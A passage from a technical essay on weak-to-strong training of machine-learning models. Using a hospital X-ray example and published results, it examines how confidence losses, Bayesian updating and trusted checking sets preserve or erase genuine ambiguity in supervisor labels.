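| Summed loss, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 60% | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.778 | 0.527 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.984 | 0.556 |

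The reverse losses depend only on the label, so they treat all the scans alike and correct nothing in group B. The confidence loss corrects group B and gives a lower overall loss than plain training, despite the damage in group A. With equal weights, it reduces the overall loss as long as fewer than about 79% of the scans are ambiguous. At α = 0.75, the limit is about 64%.

An average can still hide a serious harm. Suppose the second scan settles every case in group A, and the hospital orders it for any patient whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.85. With the true probabilities, all 500 ambiguous patients would get the scan. A student trained at α = 0.75 gives them each a probability of 0.9, so none of them get it, and 200 get a cast that the scan would have shown to be unnecessary.

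Some of the theory still appears to favour confident students. Xu and colleagues conclude from their inequality for the student's gain that lower entropy in the student's predictions makes a gain more likely. For a student at 0.9 in group A, the inequality implies, if the remainder ε is ignored, that the student's loss will be 0.226 lower than the supervisor's. It is actually 0.311 higher, so ε must be at least 0.54. The conclusion holds only if ε stays small after sharpening, and here it doesn't.

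The reverse-KL paper by Yao and colleagues gives a condition that fits this case better. A student is sure to improve on its supervisor if, for every answer, the student's probability lies between the supervisor's and the true one. In group A the supervisor's probability and the true probability are both 0.6, so the student meets the condition only by predicting 0.6.

### Whether the benchmarks could have shown the cost

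The main results for the confidence loss and the comparison of five losses all use accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it can't detect the harm in group A, even when the test questions are ambiguous.

Some of them probably are ambiguous. Burns and colleagues' language tasks include classifying the sentiment of tweets, making moral judgments, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers often disagree about the last of these, but the benchmark still marks one answer as correct, so a sharpened student loses no points for being certain of that answer.

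Measuring the loss on held-out answers would help, but training with the confidence loss could still score better than plain training, as it does for the X-rays. A calibration test could also mislead. With equal weights, the student gives 0.8 to 800 scans, of which 300 are a clear yes and 500 are ambiguous. About 600 of those patients, or 75%, need a cast, so the student looks only slightly overconfident. Its underconfidence on the clear yes scans partly hides its overconfidence in group A. (The calibration experiments by Yao and colleagues used one of the same datasets, but with plain training, so they don't measure the effect of sharpening.) A better test would score the ambiguous inputs separately, which requires paired labels or a task with known true probabilities.

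### When every input has one answer

The objection is much weaker if the hospital knows that every scan determines the answer, because then group A is empty and there is no ambiguity to erase. Some real tasks are like this. A digit of π has one value, and a chess puzzle normally has one best first move. On such tasks it is reasonable to let a strong student disagree with an uncertain supervisor, and the confidence loss is a sensible way to do it.

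But the student may also be ignorant. Suppose it picks the right answer to 80% of such questions and can't tell which 20% it gets wrong. Its average loss is 0.500 if it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8, and 0.929 if it gives 0.99. Knowing that each question has one answer justifies discarding the supervisor's uncertainty, but the student should be only as confident as its own accuracy warrants.

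## Treating the label as evidence

Instead of matching the supervisor's 0.6, a student could treat it as a report from a source that may know less than it does. Someone who hears a report doesn't have to adopt it. They can ask how likely the source would be to give that report if the answer were yes, and how likely if it were no, and then adjust their own opinion. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

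$$\text{new odds of yes} = \text{student's odds of yes} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{yes, what the student knows})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{no, what the student knows})}$$

The odds of yes are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

The X-ray supervisor writes 0.6 on every scan. That label is certain to appear whether or not the patient needs a cast, so the ratio is 1 and the student keeps its own predictions. If the student can read the scans, it predicts 0.6 in group A and close to 1 or 0 in group B. Those predictions are right for all 1,000 scans, a result none of the sharpening methods achieved.

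### What a label of 0.6 can add

Other supervisors do know something, and the right adjustment then depends on how their evidence relates to the student's. In these three cases, yes and no are equally common overall:

| Where the supervisor's 0.6 comes from | Student's probability before | Correct probability after | Result of multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that the student has already taken into account | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
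| Separate evidence | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The same ambiguity that the student sees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the supervisor might base its label only on whether the bone is out of line. That label would be useful to someone who hadn't seen the scan. But a student that already uses the bone's position can predict the label whatever the answer is, so the label adds no information about the answer. A student that receives every pixel but hasn't learned that the bone's position matters would still gain from the label.

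For the second row, suppose the supervisor examined the patient's arm while the student saw only the scan. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{q}{1-q} \div \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here s is the student's probability of yes, q is the supervisor's, s′ is the combined one, and π is the overall share of yes answers. Dividing by the last term avoids counting the base rate twice, since both s and q already include it. If yes and no are equally common, a student at 0.9 and a supervisor at 0.6 give odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. In the hospital, where 60% of patients need a cast, the supervisor's 0.6 matches the base rate, so the student stays at 0.9. Without the division, this uninformative label would raise the student's probability to 0.93.

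The 0.93 is right for this patient, but it doesn't change what a student should predict from the scan alone. Among patients with the same scan, some examinations will point the other way. Suppose the supervisor writes either 0.6 or 0.4. With a true probability of 0.9 given the scan, 58% of these patients will get a 0.6, which raises the combined probability to 0.931, and 42% will get a 0.4, which lowers it to 0.857. The average across all these patients is still 0.9.

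In the third row, the student and supervisor have both correctly recognised that the scan leaves the answer open. Multiplying their odds gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 0.69, as if there were two pieces of evidence for yes. Ten such reports would give 0.98, and more would bring the result even closer to certainty, although each report correctly describes the ambiguity.

You can't tell which row applies from the numbers alone, but you may be able to if you know the outcomes for some patients. Among scans that the student scores at 0.6, the label adds information only if the share of patients who need a cast varies with the label.

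### When to defer

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of expert, following Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert has more information than you do, while an analyst expert may have less but is better at judging what the information implies.

If a database expert knows everything you know and reasons well, you should adopt their probability. With an analyst expert, you should first share what you know, then adopt the probability they give.

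Plain training treats the supervisor as a database expert, because the student ends up with the supervisor's probability regardless of what the student can see in the scan. In weak-to-strong training, this is usually backwards. If the student notices everything in the scan that the supervisor does, and more, the supervisor should defer to the student.

The supervisor could still be an analyst expert. A senior radiologist with poor eyesight may miss a hairline crack but know better than the student how often such cracks need a cast. The student would then want the radiologist's probability *given that there is a crack*, which might be 0.95. The label of 0.6 doesn't contain that number, so the hospital would have to point out the crack to the radiologist and ask again.

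Often each side knows something the other doesn't, so neither should defer completely. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a family of rules for such cases. The simplest, upco, multiplies the two people's odds. It agrees with Bayes' rule if the likelihood ratio for a report of q is q/(1 − q), which is the "particular simple form" that the paper requires of the likelihoods.

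Under upco, reports of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.93, which is higher than either. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and argue that it is a strength of their rules. They seem right when the reports rest on separate evidence. Averaging the two would give 0.75, so additional weak evidence for yes would make the student less confident of yes. But when both reports describe the same ambiguity, the combined value should not be higher than both of them.

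*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a proof by Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chance, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Such an opinion can spread probability over many possible values of the chance, whereas a soft label gives a single probability.

Suppose two people each watch ten different tosses of the same bent coin, and each see six heads. If they started by treating every chance of heads as equally likely, each would give the next toss a 0.583 probability of heads. Multiplying their full distributions over the coin's chance of heads gives a combined probability of 0.591, the same as if one person had watched all 20 tosses. Multiplying only their probabilities for the next toss gives 0.66. A student that receives only the supervisor's 0.583 can't multiply the full distributions.

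(Even the first calculation would double-count the evidence if both had watched the *same* ten tosses. But this would mainly make them too sure that the chance is near 0.6, without moving their estimate of it far.)

### Limiting the supervisor's total influence

A supervisor may provide millions of training labels. Even if each one changes the student's beliefs only slightly, together they can outweigh everything the student had learned before.

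One proposal for weak-to-strong training treats labels as virtual evidence, which multiplies the odds of a claim by a chosen factor instead of treating the claim as certain. Doubling the odds, for example, moves a probability of 2/3 to 4/5. A developer could use larger factors for the labels most likely to be right. However, a fixed factor only slows imitation of the supervisor, so the proposal also gives each new label less weight than the one before, which keeps the supervisor's total influence within a set limit.

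Suppose the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of its own reading of the scans over the theory that every patient has a 0.6 chance of needing a cast. The losses calculated earlier show that its own reading fits the supervisor's labels worse by an average of 1.444 − 0.673 = 0.771 nats per scan. At full weight, about nine labels are enough to make the two theories equally likely, and after 1,000 labels the student's own reading has a negligible probability. If the supervisor's total weight is limited to that of five labels, the odds will still be about 21 to 1 in favour of the student's reading.

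The limit preserves ambiguity that the student has recognised, since nothing in the procedure rewards it for being more certain. But the limit is a target for training to approximate, and the proposal doesn't define how to measure a label's influence, which a developer would need to do to limit the total. If the weights shrink too slowly, the student will still incur a small loss for every disagreement. The patterns it learns from the supervisor may also be wrong. The proposal also gives no new reason to expect students to do well on unfamiliar inputs or to exceed human performance.

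Someone also has to choose the limit, which is supposed to represent how much evidence the supervisor provides. The hospital doesn't know that the right limit for reading these X-rays is zero.

### Combining the label with the student's prediction

Rolf, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Label Uncertainty with Implicit Posterior Models*, turn something very like the odds formula into a training loss. They treat each label as a prior, an opinion about a hidden answer before anyone has looked at the input. For input i and answer c, they combine the label p with the student's prediction s:

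$$r_i(c) \propto \frac{p_i(c)\,s_i(c)}{\bar s(c)}$$

Rolf and colleagues calculate s̄(c), the average probability that the student gives to answer c, over each batch of examples. The formula is the one for separate evidence, with s̄(c) as the base rate. Training then reduces the difference between the student's prediction and the combined one.

The method can extract a lot from weak labels. In one test on handwritten digits, each label only ruled out one wrong digit, giving the other nine a probability of 1/9 each. The trained student picked the right digit 97% of the time. In another test, GPT-2 supplied topic probabilities for about 12,000 *New York Times* articles, and a very simple classifier learned from them. GPT-2's top answers scored 86.3% on a measure of accuracy, while the classifier scored 87.2% with plain cross-entropy and 93.2% with the new loss.

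Rolf and colleagues want the student to end up certain because they assume that each input has one hidden answer. The effect on real ambiguity depends on the labels. They show that if every label is the same, the loss is at its minimum whenever the student's average prediction matches the label. The true probabilities for the X-rays average 0.6, so a student that already predicted them would keep them. But the loss would be just as low if the student predicted 0.6 for every scan, or gave a confident yes on any 600 scans and a confident no on the rest.

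If the labels differ between scans, the loss can erase ambiguity. Suppose half the scans in a new pile have a true probability of 0.6, the other half have 0.4, and the supervisor labels them all correctly. The average prediction is 0.5, so when the student correctly predicts 0.6 for the first half, combining that prediction with the label gives 0.69. Once the student has moved to 0.69, the combined probability is 0.77. Each step counts the same label again as new evidence, so the student's prediction for these scans moves towards 1.

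In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) have the student rewrite the supervisor's labels, then train it on the new ones. They put some of the supervisor's questions and answers into the student's prompt, add a new question, and record the student's answer. The examples show what sort of answer is wanted, and the student supplies the content from its own knowledge.

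In their clearest experiment, small language models answered questions in the style of a pirate and often got the facts wrong. One answer named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other pirate answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman.

The table shows results for a stronger student, GPT-4o-mini, with Llama-2-7B as the supervisor. GPT-4o scored the student's answers to TruthfulQA questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

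| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Student rewrites the supervisor's answers first | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Supervisor trains a medium-sized model, which trains the student | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Student trains on both the supervisor's answers and its own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The last method stands in for the confidence loss, which Somerstep and colleagues couldn't use because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders change the loss for these models. This method kept the facts but lost most of the style. Rewriting kept most of both, although the style score was only 5.70 with Falcon-7B as the supervisor.

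On mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the supervisors' answers often made it substantially worse than it had been before, while training on rewritten answers improved it. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were small. Somerstep and colleagues argue that the trained student should be compared with the untrained one, and that a student that beats its supervisor may still have lost abilities in training.

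Rewriting could preserve ambiguity if the student's own probabilities are right. In the hospital example, such a student would answer yes for about 60% of the scans in group A, and training on those answers would bring its probability of yes back to 0.6. If it always chose the more likely answer, the ambiguity would disappear. The experiments measured content, style and accuracy, so they don't show which happens.

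### Learning from several supervisors

With several supervisors, a student can also learn how much they differ. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used up to five small language models to label science questions. They trained a larger model to predict a Dirichlet distribution over the label probabilities. In principle, a narrow distribution around 0.6 could represent ambiguity, and a wide one ignorance.

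But the main part of their loss doesn't teach the student this difference. The student outputs a positive number αc for each answer c, and the sum of these numbers, α0, determines how narrow the distribution is. For a label that names answer c, the loss is

$$\ln \alpha_0 - \ln \alpha_c = -\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

This loss term depends only on αc/α0, the mean of the distribution. α values of 6 and 4 give the same loss as 600 and 400, although the second pair describes a much narrower distribution. Another term discourages the student from supporting answers that a label contradicts. It affects the width, but its effect on split labels is the same whether the split comes from ambiguity or ignorance.

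The supervisors were between 69% and 73% accurate. These are the student's results with all five, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy without the confidence loss | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the losses for the five supervisors' labels | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Predict a Dirichlet distribution | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when combined with the confidence loss, which pushes predictions away from 0.6 even where 0.6 is correct. The 1.3-point gain is about twice the typical variation between runs.

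Each science question has a right answer, so the differences between Cui and colleagues' supervisors come from the supervisors' mistakes. Cui and colleagues, however, present these differences as a stand-in for differences in human opinion.

Their method avoids one error by averaging the supervisors' labels. If five supervisors all give 0.6, the average is 0.6, whereas multiplying their odds would give 0.88. Without the confidence loss, the student's mean prediction would therefore be about right in group A, at 0.6. It would also be 0.6 in group B, where the supervisors share the same ignorance.

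### Deciding which labels to trust

A developer who has some correct answers can use them to estimate where the supervisor is reliable. Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, do this in three steps. They first train the student on the supervisor's labels. They then fit a second model, called a Gaussian process, to a small set of trusted answers, using the features that the student has learned. For every input, this model gives a new label and a variance, which is small near the trusted examples and larger further away. Finally, they train the student on the new labels, multiplying the size of each training step by

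$$e^{-\beta\,\Sigma(x)}$$

where Σ(x) is the variance and β is a constant. With β = 1, a variance of 0 gives a full step and a variance of 2 gives about 14% of one. Where the trusted examples say little, the student therefore stays close to what it learned from the supervisor.

On one set of tweets, a student trained first on a crude word-list supervisor's labels and then on the trusted answers scored 0.708 for classifying sentiment. Training it on the second model's labels raised the score to 0.720, and adjusting the step sizes raised it to 0.747. On a second set of tweets, the three scores were 0.644, 0.659 and 0.683.

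This method can preserve ambiguity. The variance mostly depends on how close an input is to the trusted examples, so an ambiguous scan near many of them can have low variance. If 60% of their outcomes are yes, the new label will be near 0.6, and the student will take nearly full steps towards it.

In the X-ray example, though, the first step could make the method fail. The second model receives each scan only as features that the student learned from the supervisor's labels, which were all 0.6. If the student began with no knowledge of X-rays, training on those labels wouldn't teach it features that separate the clear scans. The second model would then be unable to separate the trusted examples from the two groups, and would give every scan about 0.6. Starting from a student that can already read the scans would help, as long as the first step doesn't remove the useful features.

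In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use correct answers to train a classifier that predicts whether the *student* will answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise they use the supervisor's label, after moving it 10% of the way towards the average label of similar questions.

They tested this on three sets of yes/no questions, with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion:

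| Accuracy | Science questions | Reading comprehension | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, plain training | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Student, selective training | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training's gains over the confidence loss are modest. The difference on reading comprehension was larger with GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor. The student scored 68.6% with selective training but 62.2% with the confidence loss, which was below the supervisor's 64.9%.

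In the hospital example, selective training could give the right labels. Even a perfect reader would be correct on only 60% of group A, so the classifier should give those scans about 0.6. That is below the cutoff, so the student would train on the supervisor's label of 0.6. In group B, a perfect reader would nearly always be correct, so the student would train on its own answers.

But the cutoff erases milder ambiguity. If the true probability for some scans were 0.9, a perfect reader would answer yes and be correct 90% of the time. Those scans would pass the cutoff, and if the student's own label is a plain yes, that label would replace a correct 0.9 with 1. When the student isn't confident, the method uses the supervisor's label. This gives the right probability in group A only because the supervisor's 0.6 happens to be right there. If the true probability in that group were 0.5, the student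 would still learn 0.6.

### When the supervisor decides what the question is

The discussion so far has assumed that the student and supervisor are answering the same question. In practice, the student may have only the labels from which to learn what the question is, and if it overrides them, it may confidently answer a different question.

Suppose the hospital treats small, stable fractures with a splint instead of a cast. The supervisor's labels reflect this rule, but the student was trained without it, on data from other hospitals where fractures need casts. When the student correctly identifies a small, stable fracture on a scan, it wrongly gives a 0.99 probability that the patient needs a cast, and treats the supervisor's lower label as evidence that the supervisor missed the fracture.

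The hospital, as supervisor, sets the rule for which fractures call for a cast. It doesn't quite fit either kind of expert, because it has neither better evidence about which fractures meet that rule nor better judgment about the evidence.

The pirate experiment has the same structure. The small models were unreliable about films, but the student could learn about style only from their answers. Someone who measured only factual accuracy would have picked the method that lost most of the style as the best of the three.

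A student can use the labels to work out the task as well as the answer. Suppose the supervisor says no to ten small fractures in a row. If every fracture needed a cast and the supervisor overlooked 30% of them at random, the chance of ten noes would be about 6 in a million. If small fractures don't need a cast and the supervisor says no to 90% of them, the chance is about 35%. The labels are about 59,000 times as likely under the second theory, so even a student who reads X-rays much better than the supervisor should accept the hospital's rule.

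A third theory is that every fracture does need a cast, but the supervisor can't recognise small ones and so says no to 90% of them. This theory predicts the same labels as the hospital's rule, so no number of further labels would separate the two. The student should override the supervisor if the third theory is true and obey if the second is.

The theory of Somerstep and colleagues excludes this case. It treats a strong model as a mixture of possible tasks, and they prove that the error from choosing the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, assuming that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any of the other tasks. That assumption seems reasonable in the pirate example, since getting a film's cast wrong doesn't look like a different style of speech. It fails in the splint example, where a mistake on one task looks just like a correct answer to another.

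The objection also makes it harder to limit the supervisor's influence. A limit low enough to protect the student's reading of the scans may be too low for the student to learn the hospital's rule. Labels should probably have a lot of influence over which question the student answers and much less over how it answers. Rewriting the labels comes fairly close to this, but the two kinds of influence can't always be separated, as the third theory shows.

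### Checking with a small trusted set

To settle the matter, the hospital could have a trusted committee carefully decide whether each of a few patients with small fractures needs a cast, then compare those decisions with the student's predictions. If the student gives each patient a 0.99 probability of needing a cast, its predictions imply only a 1 in 10,000 chance of two independent decisions against one.

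A trusted set can also reveal that a student has become too certain in group A. If 60% of those patients need a cast, the chance that ten of them all do is about 0.6%. Ten outcomes will therefore nearly always include at least one no, to which a student at 0.99 assigns a probability of only 1%. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7 would take far more outcomes, but confusing those two is a smaller mistake.

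The hospital should check scans on which the student and supervisor disagree strongly, rather than a random sample, because those are the scans where overriding the supervisor matters. If 1% of all scans show small fractures, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

There is good evidence that a trusted set can be useful even when it is too small to train on alone. Dehghani and colleagues also tested their method on ranking search results, with trusted judgments for only about 250 queries. On one document collection, a student trained only on those judgments scored 0.179, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A student trained only on a simple supervisor's labels scored 0.270, and the full method scored 0.312. So the student learned most of the task from the supervisor's labels, and the full method used the trusted judgments to correct what it had learned.

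The check is weaker when the trusted answers come from a different task. A hospital that checked its student on broken wrists would learn little about when to trust it on spines. Lang, Huang and Li trained their classifier on one set of science questions with known answers, then measured how well it recognised the student's correct answers on other tasks. Guessing would score 50% on their measure. The classifier scored 89% on other science questions and about 80% on reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, but only 48% on mathematics problems, where a classifier trained on such problems scored 69%.

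It also matters who provides the trusted answers. If the same radiologist relabels the scans more slowly, the new labels will still reflect the hospital's rule about splints, but they will also miss any fractures the radiologist can't recognise. Following up the patients would reveal the missed fractures, but whether a bone was broken doesn't determine what the hospital wants to do about it. A good trusted set therefore needs both the follow-up results and the hospital's rule.

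For some future tasks, neither may be available. Lang, Huang and Li give the example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which people couldn't reliably evaluate. Developers could collect trusted answers about small programs, but they would have to assume that the student is still answering the same question when it writes large ones. They couldn't test that assumption with the trusted answers, which cover only small programs.

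The hospital is in a better position because it can talk to its supervisor. When the student finds a small fracture on a scan labelled "no", someone can ask the radiologist whether they missed it or decided it doesn't count.
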